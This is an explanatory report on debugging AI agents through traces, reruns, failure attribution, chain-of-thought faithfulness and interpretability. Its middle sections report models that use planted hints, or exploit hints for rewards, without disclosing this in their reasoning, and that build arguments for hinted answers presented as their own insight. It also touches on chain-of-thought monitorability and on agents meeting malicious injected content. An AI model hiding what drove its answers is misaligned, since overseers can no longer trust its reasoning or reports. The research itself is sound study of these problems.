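Fiddler adds evaluator scores to the spans. The customer picks an evaluator, the spans it should grade, and the parts of each span it should read. Fiddler supplies some evaluators, and customers can write others as instructions to a language model. CrowdStrike says Fiddler's purpose-built models cut the cost of evaluation by up to 98% by avoiding calls to outside language models. Fiddler also has models called Centor that block malicious prompts and harmful outputs while an agent is running (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

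One of Fiddler's evaluators, "RAG Faithfulness", is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has just found. Here "faithfulness" means that the documents support the answer, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use the word to mean that an explanation is true to what the model did.

Evaluators can also be wrong about whether an agent succeeded. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used a language model to judge 660 runs by airline and retail support agents, and it labeled 99% of them failures. When they ranked the runs by the judge's confidence, a failed run ranked as more suspicious than a successful one only 43% of the time, no better than guessing. Success depended on the final state of the company's database, and an agent could end a conversation just as politely whether or not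 it had done the job. They tested one judge with one prompt, and did not test Fiddler's evaluators.

### A refund that the agent should have approved

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on unopened headphones. The shop extended its return period from 14 to 30 days in January 2026. The agent refuses the refund, and the shop's engineer opens the trace.

| Span | Step | What the trace shows | Time |
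|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Headphones, €80, delivered 24 days ago | 0.2 s |
| 2 | Search the shop's policies | Found the 2024 policy (14 days) and the 2026 policy (30 days), in that order | 0.4 s |
| 3 | Call the language model | Received the customer's message, the order and both policies; answered that the 14-day limit had passed | 2.1 s |
| 4 | Send the reply | Sent | 0.3 s |

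No step raised an error, so a dashboard might count this as a success. The RAG Faithfulness evaluator might also give the refusal a good score, because one of the retrieved documents supports it.

The trace still shows the engineer that the order details were right and that the search returned the current policy, along with an outdated one that should not have been there. The mistake first appears in span 3, where the model applied the 14-day limit although the 30-day limit was in its prompt.

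The trace does not show why the model did that. It may have favoured the first document in the list, or the old policy may have matched the customer's wording more closely. The shop's instructions may have made the model less likely to give refunds. The old policy may even have had no effect, since EU law gives customers 14 days to return most online purchases and the model could have learned that number in training. If the model wrote out its reasoning, the trace would include the text, but that text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

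### Rerunning the step

The engineer can test whether the old policy mattered by running span 3 again without it. She keeps the customer's message, the order and the new policy unchanged, and sends them to the same version of the model. The trace supplies the inputs, but she has to run the model again to get the answer, as with most of the attribution methods described earlier.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses this method on agents that search for information. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps everything before that point the same, and lets the agent continue. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) also keeps the earlier steps fixed, because an agent that starts over may take a different path for unrelated reasons.

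The engineer has to rerun the prompt several times with the old policy and several times without it, then compare the refusal rates, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the model would refuse this refund 60% of the time with both policies in its prompt. If the old policy had no effect, a single rerun without it would still approve the refund 40% of the time, and she would wrongly conclude that the old policy had caused the refusal.

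If she runs each version five times, she might get three refusals with the old policy and none without it. That looks convincing, but if the policy made no difference, all three refusals would still fall in the first group one time in 12. With 20 runs of each version, she might get 12 refusals and one refusal, a difference of 55 percentage points. The approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

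Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates and $n$ is the number of runs of each version. With rates of 60% and 5% and 20 runs, the margin is 24 points, so the old policy almost certainly matters, but the size of its effect is unclear. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 110 runs of each version.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, collected 62 failed runs from real agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. They returned to a random step in each run, repeated the agent's own action, and let the agent continue. The agents succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction. Someone who changed a step and reran the agent once could easily have mistaken one of these successes for the effect of the change.

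Deleting the old policy also shortens the prompt and moves the new policy to the top. The engineer could rule out those effects by replacing the old policy with an irrelevant document of the same length. She could also swap the order of the two policies to test whether the model tends to use whichever comes first. If the search had returned two copies of the old policy, deleting one might change nothing because the other would remain, as with the two warning signs in the fraud example.

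The apparent source of a text can also affect how a model responds to it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that kept a false claim the same but changed whether it appeared as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. The change raised the models' rate of open correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. Someone reading a single trace could not have seen this effect.

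Reruns are harder when the agent has already changed something, such as by paying a refund. The engineer then needs a copy of the shop's systems as they were just before the step, and that copy may not be exact. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one. Nine of the restored copies behaved differently from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time.

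The saved copies left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Copies of the same state agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, every copy matched the original run. The earlier differences from the original run never changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed program instead of a language model to choose the actions. They add that exact repetition may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers, so the engineer has to compare rates over many runs.

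*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an open-source tool, automates much of this work. It reruns a step many times, measures how the outcomes change, and uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that interact. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it has been validated only on two synthetic examples so far.

### When the trace is enough

An engineer may not need any of this for most day-to-day failures. She needs to stop the agent from refusing valid refunds, and she can already see an obvious repair from the trace: remove the 2024 policy from the search index. She should do that whether the model preferred the old policy for its position or its wording. Many other faults are just as visible, such as a search that returns nothing or a tool that times out.

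The main problem is also often outside the model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 traces from multi-agent systems, which found that poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as mistakes by individual models. An engineer can fix a badly designed hand-off between two agents without knowing how either model works.

Canale and Soulis's results also support this case. Their hardest tasks put some of the information in images, such as delivery slips with handwritten dates. In 17 of the 33 failures on those tasks, the agent never opened an attachment, which anyone could see from the list of tool calls. These failures were easier to repair than those in which the agent had looked at the images, because often the agent just had to be made to look.

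This is a strong argument for buying a tracing tool, and it probably holds for most faults in the software around the model. It is weaker when the model received everything it needed and still produced a bad result. If the 14-day limit came from the model's training, removing the old policy would not stop the refusals, and the engineer would discover that only by rerunning the agent.

Counting events across many traces can also suggest a false cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 24,000 runs in which agents encountered malicious content. The test's designers had put that content in a response from an online service in 84.6% of the tasks, and it was there in 84.9% of the successful attacks. A dashboard that counted only successful attacks would make service responses look especially dangerous, but after adjusting for other differences, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear sign that they were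 riskier than local files.

### Finding the responsible step

Reading traces takes time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

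Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an older language model, in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows averages over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
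| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the responsible agent but was worse than guessing for finding the mistaken step. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. They were more useful for narrowing the search. In the hand-built system, reading the whole log got within five steps of the labelled mistake 43% of the time. All three methods also identified the agent that most often caused failures in that system, so they may help a team decide what to improve even when they are wrong about individual runs.

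The labels are a weakness of this test. The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the experts judged this from the logs, without running the corrected version. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger successor, Who&When Pro, that avoids this problem. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they knew the inserted error had caused the failure. Inserted errors may, however, be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

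High scores on other tests may mean little, because Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the trace, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. Many failed agents give up, and the labels often mark the step where they do so as the failure. Naagarajan and Streif also looked for a step after which success was no longer possible, but they could confirm one by replay in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In those 66 cases, the last-step rule did about as well as chance.

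This definition is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues use. An agent that gives up too early may have made a correctable mistake, even though it could still have completed the task. In a trace like that, which step counts as the cause of the failure depends on the tool's definition.

Canale and Soulis don't use labels. They show a language model a failed run and ask it to replace one action. They then restore the state before that action, make the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate when they repeat the agent's own action instead. One trap in their refund tasks is an outdated policy, as in the invented trace.

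Grok 4.7, the best of 13 recent models, scored 51.3 points (95% confidence interval, 40 to 63). Its corrections led to success 55.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% for repeating the original actions. The other models scored between 32 and 48 points, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the 62 failures, no model's corrections led to success.

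These scores are not comparable with the 14.2% from 2025, because Canale and Soulis accept any correction that works, even one long after the first mistake. But they suggest that current models can often find a useful repair. One run shows why a plausible diagnosis still needs testing. Most models corrected an email near the end, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three out of five when it repeated its original action at that step.

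Agreement with other models was also a poor guide to how well a model repaired failures. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

In CrowdStrike's announcement, Fiddler's chief executive, Krishna Gade, says that companies need both to intervene when agents go off course and to explain why it happened. Canale and Soulis tested whether models that are good at explaining failures are also good at intervening. They had four of the models watch the same 62 runs as they unfolded, without knowing the outcome, and let each model replace one action before the agent did something irreversible.

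Three of the models did about as well as when they saw the finished run. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, fell from 45.2 points to 30.6. In 81% of its interventions, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the action the agent was about to take. It also tended to step in early, so the agent still made the later decision itself and could repeat the mistake.

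## Written reasoning as an explanation of a language model's answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trace can include that text. In the refund example, the engineer might open span 3 and read that the return period is 14 days, the headphones arrived 24 days ago, and the customer is therefore too late. This text gives an apparent reason for the refusal, but it doesn't show where the model got the 14-day figure, and the model may have been likely to refuse before it wrote any of it.

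Readers often treat a language model's written reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought (CoT), as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used CoT and estimated that 244 of them also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

Three kinds of text can look alike on an engineer's screen:

- Raw reasoning is what the model writes before its answer. A language model produces text piece by piece and takes everything written so far as input, so the reasoning can influence the answer.
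- A reasoning summary is a shorter version that the provider shows instead. The model did not use the summary to reach its answer. Redwood Research (2026), in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, tested ten GPT models, four Gemini models and several recent Claude models that expose only summaries.
- A self-explanation is what the model writes when someone asks for its reasons. If the model has already answered, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer.

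### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the usual test of written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion, that pushed the model towards a particular answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The table describes the six kinds of hint, using option B as the hinted answer.

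| Hint | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| User's opinion | The user thinks the answer is B but wants to hear the model's view |
| Earlier answer | A scripted conversation in which the model has already chosen B |
| Visual marker | Ten examples with a black square next to the answer, then the real question with a square next to B |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question, with B in the answer field |
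| Grader code | A leaked checking program that accepts only B |
| Unauthorised access | A message that the model has got into the system without permission and that the answer is B |

Chen and colleagues asked the model each question without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to an option it had not chosen. They treated a switch to the hinted option as evidence that the model had used the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it.

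Young reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Results from 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate was 79% for hints attributed to unauthorised access, 54% for those attributed to an expert, and 36% for those attributed to the model's own earlier answer.

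These rates depend heavily on who does the judging. Young used two methods, and the table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

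Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method but seventh by the first. One likely reason is that the keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning depended on it.

Redwood Research found a similar problem when it tried to reproduce the 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A recent judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the reasoning as much more faithful than Chen and colleagues had. On the same transcripts, an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, came close to their figure. DeepSeek-R1 also followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study, which Redwood Research could not explain. The 25% and 39% are therefore not very reliable as absolute rates. Comparisons between models scored by the same judge are more reliable, though Young's table shows that even rankings can change.

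Several of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, had said that such tests no longer worked because its models had largely stopped using the hints. But Redwood Research tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed hints. Recent Claude models did so less often than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint and rarely mentioned it, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned hints fairly often. The GPT models show only summaries of their reasoning, so the hint could be missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summary.

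All 30 models were more likely to disclose a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the method, because a model that gets a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without needing the hint, and then it has no reason to mention one. The gap was still 19 points after Redwood Research removed questions that a model sometimes got right on its own. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 95% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but under 2% of helpful ones. This pattern helps engineers because they mostly read the traces of failures, where models are more likely to disclose a hint.

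In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models in October. They used only questions that each model could usually answer without help and put a wrong answer in the metadata. All 11 models followed this hint more often than chance. The best two models followed it without mentioning it 3 percentage points more often than chance, and GPT-5.5, the worst, did so 38 points more often than chance.

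OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though this finding comes largely from adversarial tests.

An explanation can also be lost if a company stores only the model's replies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its reply to the user. In 11.8%, it appeared in neither. A log of only the replies would therefore have missed most of the disclosures.

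### Tasks that are too hard without written reasoning

A language model can easily use a hint that the answer is B without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it writes, and copying a letter takes very little. But if the hint is a long calculation whose result is the answer, the model may have to write out the intermediate steps. Dhoot and colleagues credit this argument to Emmons and colleagues (2025), who tested it on Google's Gemini models.

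*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) tests the same idea more strictly. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and used maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers that the model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. However, the models usually ignored clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them pay attention. That prompt may also have made them mention clues more often.

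Dhoot and colleagues did not need such a prompt. When they replaced the simple hint with one that required computation, GPT-5.5's rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell from 38 points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints but nearly always disclosed them. Qwen3.5-122B was the exception, with a rate of undisclosed hint-following 17 points above chance, although it received a different type of complex hint. The experiment could not show whether models ignored complex hints because they could not decode them or because they were less willing to use them after reasoning openly.

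Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much better each model decoded a hint when it could write out its steps. For hints that involved multiplying large numbers, writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A company that changes models could therefore lose some of this protection without changing the task. But the models often wrote out their steps even when they didn't need to. Across all the models and types of complex hint, they followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time.

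In the refund case, the model needs no calculation to pick up "14 days" from an old policy, so the policy works like a simple hint, which the model can use without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The engineer would probably learn more from the written reasoning of an agent that had to reconcile 40 invoices.

### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test itself. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

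Researchers took reasoning from small models that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. So some of the reasoning helped produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterward, even though it did not mention the hint.

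They also mixed prompts and reasoning from different runs to measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. The table applies this method to the refund, with invented numbers.

| Prompt | Reasoning text | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| New policy only | Written with the new policy only | 5% |
| Both policies | Written with the new policy only | 15% |
| New policy only | Written with both policies | 45% |

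Adding the old policy to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the same raises the chance of refusal by 10 percentage points, which is the direct effect. Keeping the prompt the same but substituting the reasoning the model wrote when given both policies raises it by 40 points, which is the indirect effect. Most of the old policy's influence would therefore pass through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions that policy.

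Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect on all three tasks with all three small models when hints were presented as a professor's opinion. For hints in metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes that direct route as a shortcut from prompt to answer, and treats reasoning as unfaithful when the answer relies on it. By that definition, reasoning that omits a hint can still be faithful if the hint affects the answer through the reasoning text.

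Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models often mention a hint if they get more attempts. They sampled each answer 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would mention it:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90% at 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference for the small models.

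This argument is weaker than the one about indirect effects. The score can never fall as $k$ rises, and it can make rare mentions look common. If 16 of 128 samples mention the hint, the score is 12.5% at $k = 1$ but about 90% at $k = 16$. The engineer has only one trace from her agent. Chen and colleagues' finding that the unfaithful reasoning was longer also suggests that lack of space was not the main problem.

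Some reasoning also misrepresents where the answer came from, which is a separate problem from being incomplete. Dhoot and colleagues tracked OLMo-3 through its training. After the first stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often. When it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present this as its own insight.

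This can happen without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases in which models reached answers through clearly illogical steps that their written reasoning did not acknowledge. People verified 13 such cases from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in all 13 the same model identified a step as illogical when it reviewed the reasoning in a separate chat.

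Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not prove that the rest of the text is false. If the agent did apply a 14-day limit, its reasoning is accurate but incomplete. The engineer wants to know where the limit came from, so the omission matters to her as much as a false statement would.

### Whether reasoning has to be faithful to be useful

METR argues that reviewers should treat written reasoning as the model's scratchpad and ask whether it contains enough to reveal a problem. To test this, METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the maths problems and the reasoning, but not the prompts that might have contained clues. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs without one. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, which the models often did not mention.

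A model's written reasoning can show that the model used a clue, even if the reasoning never mentions it. In one of METR's illustrations, a model tries to solve a problem, fails, and then announces the right answer as a "divine inspiration". A reader can see that the answer did not come from the work above it.

METR's problems suited this kind of detection because the models could not solve them honestly, so any correct answer had to be explained some other way. A refund refusal that cites a 14-day limit needs no such explanation. Reading the reasoning would still show the engineer that the agent had applied the wrong limit, which she could not learn from a reply that only said no. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues more generally that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

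### Asking the model afterwards

The engineer could also ask the agent why it refused. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether the agent can examine its earlier decision to answer her, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, without access to information about how it made the prediction.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets the standard that a self-explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. An explanation can therefore fail by citing an irrelevant factor or by omitting one that changed the decision.

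*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models' explanations of their own decisions about whether two database records described the same thing. These self-explanations were fluent and took little computation to produce, but they were relatively unfaithful. Post hoc methods were substantially more reliable but required much more computation. The paper's tool uses the self-explanation to decide which altered inputs to test first, which saves time without losing quality.

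Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

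$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations carried some information. Some explanations came before the answer and some after it, and the results were similar for the models' reasoning text.

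Mayne and colleagues also replaced the model's explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. These scored 2 to 4 points lower, even when the other model was stronger. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, but a small part seems to depend on information the model has about itself.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

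The engineer can run the same check on her agent. If its stated reason for refusing a return is that the 14-day limit had passed, it should approve a return after 10 days and refuse one after 20. If it refuses both in repeated tests, the limit was not the whole reason.

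## Explanations read from a language model's internal activity

The engineer can learn a lot by changing what the refund agent reads and running it again, but this gets unwieldy with long texts. If the prompt has 5,000 tokens and the reply has 200, removing each prompt token once takes 5,000 runs. Each run changes the probability of every token in the reply, which gives her a table of a million numbers. She could manage the work by removing whole documents and checking only whether the agent refuses, but she would learn only which document mattered.

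Input attribution also can't show how the model interpreted the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the apparent trigger, the word "vodka", to "champagne", and its internal activity had pointed to Russian before "vodka" appeared.

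A language model's internal activity consists of activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The model's developer can read them, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights can be downloaded. A customer of a closed service gets only text. Traces don't normally store activations, but someone with a complete trace and the same open-weight model can recompute them by running the text through the model again.

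### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build one for the old returns policy, the engineer would collect activations from prompts with and without that policy and fit a formula such as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. The weights define a direction, and the probability rises as the activation moves along it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simpler way to find a direction, by averaging a model's activations while it processes various texts about cats.

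An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two numbers in an activation are both 1 when the old policy is in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and the model's answer depends only on the first. A probe that reads the second would be right every time, but changing that number would never change the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which probes were highly accurate even on representations that researchers had randomised.

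The engineer can test whether the model uses the probe's direction by steering, which means adding or subtracting that direction while the model runs and watching the output. If subtracting the "old policy" direction makes refusals rarer, the direction can influence the answer. She should repeat the test with a random direction of the same size, because any large enough change may disrupt the model. Even a successful test doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction, because steering along a direction it normally ignores can also change the output.

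### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe finds only the property that someone trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties and learns to break activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activation $h$ into feature values, and TopK keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then maps the surviving features $z$ to $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$ that training makes as close as possible. An autoencoder described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* turns the 4,096 numbers in each activation of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, into 32,768 features.

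Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is a guess about what the feature represents. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a supposed "God" feature that might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

To test whether a feature affects the output, a researcher sets the feature's value to zero or raises it, rebuilds the activation, and lets the model continue. The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly, so the researcher should compare the result with a run that uses the autoencoder but leaves the features unchanged.

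Some features pass this test, but the features may be partly arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues cite recent work in which autoencoders trained with different random seeds found different features. In the same work, random versions of the autoencoders matched fully trained ones on measures of probing and of editing the model's behaviour.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also got negative results using these features as inputs to probes. Researcher Sam Marks objects that even a perfect set of features might not make probes generalise much better, so poor probes don't prove that the features are wrong. Researchers may also need autoencoders less than they thought. In an October 2026 analysis discussed in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's range) examined in the model Qwen3-32B have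 one main job. The post describes this finding as important but some of the excitement about it as excessive.

### A test of SHAP on internal features

SHAP can divide credit among features, which are more meaningful than single tokens. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters. They gave it sentences from film reviews and trained two probes on its features, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each probe was right about three-quarters of the time.

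SHAP was used to divide each probe's output among the features. Then 116 features were steered one at a time to measure how much each changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the measured effects. "Importance" compares only the sizes of the scores and effects, while "direction" also includes whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful".

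| Probe | Source of the scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 were statistically significant. So SHAP gave a weak indication of which features mattered and did not reliably show the direction of their effects.

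Averaging may explain why the SHAP values failed on direction. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activity in one sentence and its average activity in a reference set. Over many sentences, positive and negative differences mostly cancel, and the sign of what remains is partly due to chance. The probe's own weights don't have this problem. SHAP values for single sentences did better on direction than the averages, but their correlation with the effect of switching features off was still only about 0.1.

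Another complication is that SHAP was used to explain the probe, while the steering test measured GPT-2. SHAP values for a linear probe are exact, so they can describe the probe perfectly and still describe the language model poorly. Explanations computed on a surrogate model have the same limitation.

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much better on the neural network probe (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than they agreed with the measured effects. Agreement between the tools was no sign of accuracy here, unlike in the lending study, where the better tools tended to agree more with one another.

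Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the attributions on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions 79% of the time ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, close to chance. An engineer using attributions to find something missing from a prompt would have the same difficulty.

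### Translating activations into text

Someone still has to work out what a feature means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained a language model to describe activations in words. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

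$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the activation rebuilt from it. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This training doesn't reward the text for being true, or even readable. The two parts could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

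The researchers test whether the model uses what an explanation describes by editing the explanation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and made matching changes to other words. They then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

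Because the edited text contained "mouse", the edit may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random push to the activation had less effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the explanation had probably captured something that the model's choice depended on.

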